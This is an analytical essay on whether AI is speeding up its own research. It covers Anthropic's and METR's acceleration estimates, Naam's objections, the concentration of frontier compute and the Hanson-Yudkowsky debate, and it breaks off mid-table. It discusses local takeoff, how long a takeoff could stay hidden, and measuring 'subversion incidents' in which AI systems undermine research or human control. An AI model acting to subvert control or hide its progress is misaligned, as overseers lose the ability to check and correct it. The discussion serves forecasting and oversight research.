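If AI systems ran every experiment but people still had to choose the problems, those choices might determine how fast AI progresses. Anthropic responds that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. New designs as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude already does well.

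Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up research without acquiring good taste. It estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10% of the work. By Amdahl's law, if people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could become up to 20 times as fast. This assumes that people could direct 20 times as many projects without choosing worse ones, and that the lab had enough compute for all of them. Anthropic's own experience gives some reason to doubt this, since its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. When experiments take little human time but still need a lot of compute, choosing the right ones becomes more valuable.

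A bolder answer is that taste is an ability AI will acquire in time, like any other. Anthropic points out that AI systems once couldn't explain jokes or work out what other people were thinking, and later learned to do both. Todd develops this argument in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026). He thinks critics confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it. In his view, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities. He adds that labs can train AI on hard-to-check tasks with the usual methods, only more slowly, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks partly carry over.

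The improvement in METR's ratings fits Todd's view, but slow feedback is a serious obstacle to developing research taste in particular. An agent can learn within minutes whether its code runs, but it may take six months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. A lab can also give a model millions of programming problems to practise on, but relatively few completed research programmes to learn from.

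Todd replies that a lab may not need to teach taste directly. If AI systems found an algorithm that learned much more from each example, a small number of research programmes might be enough to learn taste from. He thinks the search for such an algorithm probably has a checkable answer, so AI systems could do it without good taste. Nobody has found one yet, and finding one could depend on someone choosing a direction that looks unpromising.

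More testing may not settle the matter quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Evaluators, like the labs, need a reliable way to tell good judgement from bad.

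## Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI systems speed up research at a frontier lab, the lab's models should also improve faster. Measuring that improvement avoids having to decide how much a line of code or an automated experiment is worth. But it requires choosing a scale that fits models from different years and a date when the pace may have changed. Both choices can greatly change the answer.

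### How a capabilities index works

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one can compare models of very different ability. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale, linking them through models tested on several of them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for an index of mathematical ability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index works on the same principle. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that

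chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer calculates the values that best fit all the results at once. The table applies the formula to two invented questions, both with a = 0.2.

| Ability of the model | Chance on a question of difficulty 130 | Chance on a question of difficulty 150 |
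|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |

A rise from 130 to 140 on the index mostly reflects better results on the easier question, while a rise from 140 to 150 mostly reflects better results on the harder one. Both count as ten points, so the index can still measure progress when an individual benchmark saturates.

The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the distance between those two models. A point near the top may not represent as much improvement as a point lower down, or may represent more. The distances between scores depend partly on assumptions about how difficult the questions are, and a different assumption can turn a straight trend line into a curve.

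### The acceleration of 2024

To measure whether progress has sped up, researchers usually plot the scores of record-setting models against their release dates. They fit one line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it. The speed-up is the second slope divided by the first.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged curves by their predictions. It took eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and fitted each to the models released up to a certain date. It then checked how well each predicted the next six months, moved the date forward and repeated the test.

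Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Two separate lines described the data best, one for older kinds of model and one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older kinds. Several other accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

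The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their training on these conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

This acceleration is weak evidence for the feedback loop, because it began before AI systems did much AI research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the break in its index to April 2024 and estimated that progress sped up by 90%. That near-doubling happened mainly because people had found better ways to train models and use computation, so another doubling could have a similar cause.

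### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its own models with a version of the index that includes internal benchmarks. Its models improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

Anthropic calculated the change in pace twice, placing the break at a different point each time. The two estimates of the old pace differ slightly, while the estimates of the new pace differ more.

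| Where the break is | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The estimates differ so much because a single model accounts for most of the change. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and the newest model is 6 points above the old trend line. If the faster pace began a year ago, it added those 6 points in twelve months, so the new pace is 21 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. If it began two months ago, it added the same 6 points in two months, so the new pace is 51 points a year, or 3.4 times the old one.

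It was also unclear whether the pace of progress had changed. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about one point above the old trend line. Mythos Preview could have been a one-time jump, perhaps because it was a larger model, and Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. But Opus 4.7 was weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Mythos Preview had probably arrived too late to help much in developing Opus 4.7.

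### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better data for its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

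METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. Brinsa notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on the company's records of what they could do.

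Those records included the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the newer internal models don't fit the view that progress took a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at about 1.7, and the new data raised the estimate to about 1.9.

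| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Benchmark scores alone are therefore consistent with both hardly any acceleration and a near tripling of the pace.

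METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. Another possibility is that other companies have sped up less.

METR based its judgement of "about twice" on the index and other evidence, some of which is secret. Most of the team agreed with it, but not all. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether the models' research judgement is improving twice as fast.

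### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Labs use more training compute every year, and the old trend already reflects this growth. Compute could explain a faster trend only if it had begun to grow faster too. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration.

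That leaves better algorithms, data and training methods, which could come from people, AI systems or the two together. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The people interviewed gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not share a single view. In a rough poll, they reported working 12 times as fast, but that isn't enough to establish how much faster the models improve.

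If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives about 1.7 from the same estimates. When causes multiply one another, how to divide a speed-up between them is partly a matter of convention. For example, new staff who run AI agents may achieve more than either would alone, and it isn't obvious which should get the credit.

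Readers also can't check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

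Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic is reasonably worried about helping other labs, since a full explanation of how it doubled its pace would be useful to them. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of progress in capabilities, and its August 2026 risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic was therefore losing one way to check its position as its estimate of the speedup approached a factor of two.

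METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already passed the threshold. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

Anthropic's August statement described how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's November estimate was of how much faster models were improving, whatever the cause. The threshold concerns how much faster models are improving, and requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. If the overall pace of progress doubled and AI alone would have raised it 1.8-fold, Anthropic could truthfully report that AI had not doubled its speed, even though it had crossed the threshold.

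Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and shortly afterward it determined that it had.

Cotra's conclusion is less certain because the policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, while METR's figure of 1.9 compares it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that period, the ratio to its fastest earlier pace would be lower. Still, an estimate this close to two is a good reason to take the precautions. The estimates are too uncertain to identify the exact month of the crossing, and a company that waits for a precise answer may get it too late.

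### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam gives the best-developed case that no explosion is visible. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI researchers.

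He argues that high benchmark scores bring much smaller gains in real research, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources because new ideas get harder to find. Better AI may then be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration in the data. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

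Public data partly supported him. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. However, its scores for individual models are also consistent with a substantial acceleration. The table splits these scores at GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, and uses only the first and last scores in each period.

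| Start of the first period | End of the second period | Points per year before and after the break | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.8 and 18.2 | 1.4 times |
| o1, December 2024 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 9.5 and 18.2 | 1.9 times |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Early August 2026, with Claude Fable 5 still holding the record | 12.8 and 14.9 | 1.2 times |

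Moving the start or end date by a few months changes the result from a slight speed-up to nearly a doubling. Naam was therefore justified in saying that public scores showed no clear acceleration, but those scores also couldn't rule one out.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is fairly strong evidence against him on this point, at least for Anthropic. The internal models, which he could not have seen, make a lasting acceleration more likely than a single jump. The evidence is weaker for the whole industry, since METR's figure for all developers is 1.4.

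His argument that the feedback is too weak holds up better. METR measured how fast AI models were improving, and AI can double that pace for a while without the process being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues also found the feedback too weak in September, but they estimated that less than a doubling of its strength would be enough. The two calculations use different models, and neither includes METR's later data.

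Cotra starts from the same premise as Naam, that ideas get harder to find, but reaches a very different conclusion. Suppose research effort has to triple every year to keep software improving at its old pace. At double the pace, a lab uses up two years' worth of easy ideas in one year, so research effort has to grow ninefold a year (3 × 3). If hiring and new chips still only triple it, AI has to triple it again every year just to maintain the doubled pace.

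By her reasoning, AI must be helping researchers far more than the doubled pace suggests. She estimates that AI would have to make them 4 to 9 times as productive to double overall progress at first, and perhaps 10 times by now. The estimate depends on METR being right that AI causes most of the acceleration, and on a simple formula that gives research labour and experiment compute similar importance. If people discovered a new set of easy improvements, as they did with reasoning models, progress could stay fast with much less help from AI.

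### A single speed-up or one that feeds itself

A doubled pace over one year can come from several processes. In this invented example, the old pace was 7.5 index points every six months.

| What happened | Gain in each of four half-years | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually good model, then the old pace | 22.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 30 | 15 |
| A one-time boost to research that fades as ideas get harder | 18, 12, 9.5, 8.5 | 30 | 18 |
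| A lasting move to a faster pace | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Acceleration that feeds itself | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 30 | 67.5 |

All four double the progress of the first year, and they become easy to tell apart only in the second year. The half-yearly gains differ from the start in principle, but labs release only a few record-setting models in six months, and Epoch AI's recent scores have margins of error of about three points either way. METR's assessment covered one year of faster progress, which makes the case of one unusually good model less likely but can't yet show that gains are growing from one half-year to the next.

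Even a growth rate can rise without any feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of frontier companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of that acceleration came from a shift in the companies' shares of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. This source of acceleration runs out once Anthropic dominates the total. An index that follows the best model from any company can similarly speed up when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

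Three further observations would strengthen the case that AI is speeding up its own progress. First, equal gains on the index would take less and less time over more than one generation of models. Second, the pace would keep rising even when staff and compute were growing no faster. Third, research would improve after better internal models became available, with a delay roughly as long as researchers need to put them to use. None of these is proof by itself, since a series of human discoveries could produce the first two.

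According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Self-feeding acceleration is therefore still possible, but the finding isn't evidence that it has begun. A lab might not notice a shortage of experiment compute, for example, until its AI systems produced more good ideas than it could test.

### What companies could measure

Better records from inside the labs would help to separate these cases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measurements in March 2026, before METR's assessment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to start tracking them, though they accept that commercially sensitive ones might go only to auditors or governments. Their recommendations single out these eleven:

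| Measurement | What it would record |
|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | How well AI systems do research tasks, including safety research |
| Randomised comparisons | How people and AI systems perform on the same work under controlled conditions |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive AI makes different teams, by their own estimates |
| High-stakes decisions | How far the company uses AI in important research decisions |
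| Researchers' time | How much of their day goes on coding, planning, checking AI's work and so on |
| Reviews of past oversight | Which defects in AI-produced work got past human checks |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermined the research or people's control over it |
| Headcount | How many researchers the company employs |
| Distribution of compute | How much computation goes to each kind of use |
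| Capital share | How much research spending goes on capital such as computing, compared with labour |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without a person's approval |

Some of these measurements are much easier to collect than others. Companies already count their staff and know how they use their compute, but randomised comparisons take considerable effort. Among the oversight measurements, reviews of past oversight take the most effort.

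No single measurement is enough to show whether AI is speeding up AI research. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that chips have become a larger expense. But if models improved ever faster while headcount and compute grew at their old rates, hiring and chips would not explain the speedup well. Combining measurements also matters for safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be concerned if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced work.

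They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, which would partly meet Anthropic's objection that detailed evidence could help its competitors. Their candidates for confidential reporting are high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and capital share. Headcount isn't among them, but outside researchers can start estimating it from public sources.

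## Concentration of frontier AI in a few companies

METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic has sped up more than the industry as a whole. If that continued, Anthropic would pull away from its rivals in a field where a handful of companies already train the strongest models. People who expect a fast takeoff sometimes cite this concentration as evidence, but it can be interpreted in other ways.

The concentration of frontier AI in a few companies may be a symptom of takeoff. In that case, the leader's better models speed up the research behind its next ones, so its gains compound and the others fall further behind. Concentration may also be a condition for a takeoff inside one company, which would need enough compute and talent to outpace everyone else. Or it may only reflect the cost of training. High development costs can concentrate an industry even when its technology doesn't improve itself.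 Two companies, for example, build most of the world's large airliners because developing one costs billions.

All of these could be true together, but only the symptom claim requires AI to be speeding up research already.

### Whether one project could outrun the world

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about "foom", their word for a very fast rise in an AI system's abilities.

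Yudkowsky expected a local foom, in which one AI system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. His main reason was that the AI projects of the time used very different designs. Even two systems that had learned about apples would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language", so transferring an improvement between them would be harder than rediscovering it. Improvements would therefore stay in the system that discovered them and compound there.

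Hanson expected growth to spread through the economy. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he warned might be a caricature, Hanson's future contains many specialised AI systems that trade knowledge and skills, and their owners and suppliers share the benefits. Hanson used the history of technology to answer the argument about designs. He argued that inventions usually come in many forms at first and later converge on one, after which groups that share improvements tend to beat loners who start from scratch.

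Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools weren't recursive enough, because the human brains that did most of the work stayed the same.

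Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information, common standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors closer together. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own further work.

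In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how a small project could become better at innovation than the rest of the world put together. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard it was coming might have imagined a blacksmith creating it alone and using it to rule the town. A project that hides its discoveries also can't earn money by selling them.

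Today's industry doesn't fit either account completely.

| Feature of the industry | Whose expectations it fits better |
|---|---|
| Nearly all frontier models use the same basic design, the transformer | Hanson |
| Training a leading model takes enormous computing power | Hanson |
| Rivals reproduce most advances within months | Hanson |
| One model does programming, mathematics and biology | Yudkowsky |
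| A few very large companies lead | Neither |

Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how much computation a well-designed AI system would need. But he was right that a system with human-like skill at something like biology research could also learn many other jobs. He was also partly right about trading between AI companies, since they still pretrain most new generations of models from scratch, and mainly methods and data spread between them.

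Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario Hanson doubts, in which a small team starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". A local takeoff of that kind would not need a concentrated industry beforehand, so today's concentration isn't evidence for it.

Some people still expect a local takeoff. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI, different from language models, could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with between zero and 30 person-years of research. If so, the takeoff could be extremely sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement, and the size of today's companies would be little help in predicting where it would start. The post acknowledges that this belief is unusual and that language models have developed very differently.

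### How compute, revenue and staff are distributed

A frontier lab has a substantial share of the world's AI resources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates how much compute the five labs with the most had at the end of 2025, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Lab | Compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million |
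| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably a little under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide | 12–16 million |

OpenAI therefore had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and all five labs probably had less than half. The rest ran other companies' language models and systems for tasks such as generating images or choosing which posts to show people.

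These figures weaken Hanson's objection but don't remove it. If innovation depended only on compute, a project with a millionth of the world's supply would have to use it about a million times as productively as everyone else to match their combined output. A company with an eighth of the supply would have to be only seven times as productive. That is still a large advantage to achieve, particularly as its rivals would also be using AI to speed up their research.

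The leading companies' share of the world's AI compute has been growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies started with 20% of the total and kept growing faster by the same margin, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Soon after that they would be using nearly all of the world's AI compute, and theirs could then grow only as fast as the total.

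Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from such companies, which gives the owners a share of the profits and some power over both labs. Hanson expected this kind of mutual dependence to keep competitors closer together.

Some AI companies rent computing power to their rivals. In 2026, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal moved compute towards one of the strongest labs, but it happened because Anthropic had paying customers and xAI had spare chips.

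Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its compute. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly reached almost $45 billion by May. Revenue pays for compute, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. This feedback can compound a leader's advantage even if people do all the research, so a rising market share is poor evidence for the symptom claim.

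The concentration of talent is harder to measure. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages to join Meta. Such offers can gather scarce expertise in one company, but they also let a rich latecomer hire the experts it lacks. Researchers take much of what they know with them when they change employers, so hiring also spreads ideas between companies.

### Chinese labs and start-ups

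China is a good test of how much concentrated compute matters, because its companies have much less of it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

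The gap won't close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the American site holds 1.475 million H100 equivalents. Even if Colossus 2 stopped growing, Horinger would have less than a tenth of its capacity in early 2028.

The United States has a large lead over China in the supply of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Export controls limit Huawei's access to the technology it would need to catch up. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 2028 output would be about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as it could get in China.

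Yet Chinese labs' models are only months behind in quality. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek, Z AI and MiniMax have also released models close behind the frontier.

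A large deficit in compute has therefore produced a fairly small delay, most likely because following takes fewer resources than leading. A follower knows which ideas worked and can learn from published papers and the leaders' products. This supports Hanson's view, but the support would be weaker if a leader's AI systems began making discoveries faster than outsiders could work out what they were.

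Start-ups can enter the field too if they can rent chips. The owner of Colossus 2, the biggest data centre, lets other companies use it, including Reflection, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024 to build AI that can program by itself. Reflection is a small challenge to the largest labs for now. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models and describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

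### Dependence on investors

The leading companies can't yet pay for this growth by themselves. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. This spending was already taking up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue.

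In autumn 2026, some investors became less willing to bear such costs. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Investors worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

If share prices fell and investors withdrew funding, a takeoff could slow before it became profitable, because labs that rent their chips have to keep paying for them. This applies even to an explosion driven by software alone, which could happen without new chips. A shortage of funding could also increase concentration without any takeoff, since weaker labs that couldn't cover their costs would close or sell themselves to stronger ones.

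### Whether the leaders are pulling away

If the concentration of frontier AI is a symptom of compounding research gains, the leading companies should pull further ahead of the followers over time. The expense of training alone may also keep the number of companies at the front small, but they could then stay close together for years.

The gap between the leading AI company and a follower can be measured in months or in points on a capabilities index, and one measure can grow while the other stays the same. If the leader improves by 15 points a year, a follower four months behind is 5 points behind. If both then improve twice as fast, the follower can stay four months behind while the gap grows to 10 points. A wider gap in points may therefore mean only that the whole industry has sped up. If the leader's advantage is compounding, the gap in months should grow too.

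The best public data compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months behind. Two other analyses use different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about the direction of the trend. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Earlier gap | Later gap | Change |
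|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 months, 7 points | 4 months, 8 points | Slightly wider |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Smallest in January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Wider |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 9.8 months in December 2024 | 3.4 months | Narrower |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, when it matched a closed model almost ten months old. A month later, the company released R1, a reasoning model much closer to the frontier. The gap seems to have shrunk since V3 but grown since R1.

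The change of one month and one point in Epoch AI's figures is too small to mean much, given the margins of error in its scores. The private tests deserve more weight than the public ones, because a developer can tune a model to published questions. The private tests suggest that the followers are further behind than Epoch AI's figure implies, but that doesn't necessarily mean the gap is growing.

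A local takeoff would require one closed lab to get far ahead of the other closed labs, not only the open-weight ones. Public results don't show such a lead, since different labs have ranked first in mathematics and in software engineering.

On public evidence, the symptom claim has so far failed its test. The cost of training explains most of the concentration, which may increase because revenue pays for compute and compute helps bring in more revenue. The condition claim has more support, since a few companies now have enough compute to make a local takeoff less far-fetched than it was in 2008. But none of them had close to a majority of the total compute at the end of 2025.

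Even a clearly widening gap wouldn't by itself support the symptom claim, because OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's, and that alone could make its models improve faster. The gap would have to widen by more than the extra compute could explain.

### How unreleased models hide the gap

These comparisons use public release dates, but the leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

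If the leading company delays releasing its models, its lead can appear to shrink while it is growing. In this invented example, the follower releases its model as soon as it is ready.

| Event | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes a model | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Leader releases it | Month 4 | Month 9 |
| Follower releases an equally good model | Month 8 | Month 12 |
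| Gap that the public sees | 4 months | 3 months |
| Leader's actual lead | 8 months | 12 months |

The leader's actual lead has grown by half, but the follower appears to be catching up in the published data. The bias can be smaller than this because followers may have unreleased models too. Between Anthropic and OpenAI, it might largely cancel out if both wait about equally long to release their models.

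The wait for new frontier models may well get longer. Mills reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to continue training new ones. OpenAI told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

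Internal use would also remove some of the forces that Hanson relied on. Rivals can't study the answers of a model they can't use, and its owner could meanwhile apply it to research. Hanson objected that such a company would give up the revenue it needs to grow. But Mills describes how companies could earn revenue without giving customers full access to the model, by selling products for business, science or mathematics that rely on it.

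Hanson and Yudkowsky briefly discussed how long anyone could hide a takeoff. Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after the first year, the world would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The labs have kept their stronger models only partly secret. Outsiders know the models exist because employees talk and the companies publish some results, but they don't know how much stronger the models are or when each was ready.

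Those dates would help a lot to settle the question, and Anthropic has already shared its own with METR. If OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese labs also gave an auditor their dates, along with scores on a common set of private tests, the auditor could calculate the real gap and publish it without revealing how any lab trained its models.

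## From trends to forecasts of takeoff

To turn any of these trends into a date for takeoff, a forecaster has to make four choices:

1. Choose a measure, such as the time horizon, a capabilities index or researchers' uplift.
2. Fit a rate to its past growth.
3. Name the level at which AI systems could take over AI research.
4. Assume what follows, for instance whether progress then keeps accelerating.

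Past data help most with the second step and much less with the third. No lab has automated its research yet, so nobody has seen what level automation requires.

### One trend, several dates

Suppose the best AI systems had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, about the most METR's tasks could then measure. Suppose also that automating research requires a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The horizon then has to double about 3.4 times. METR's original trend had a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. At three months per doubling, the horizon reaches a working month after about 10 months, in February 2027. At four months per doubling it takes about 14 months, and at seven it takes about 24, which is April 2028.

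The choice of performance level can matter even more than the rate of progress. A lab might want AI systems that succeed 80% of the time, or that can handle a year's work. The 80% horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time, had reached about three hours by April, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Level that stands for automated research | Doublings needed from April 2026 | Months at a doubling time of 3, 4 or 7 months |
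|---|---|---|
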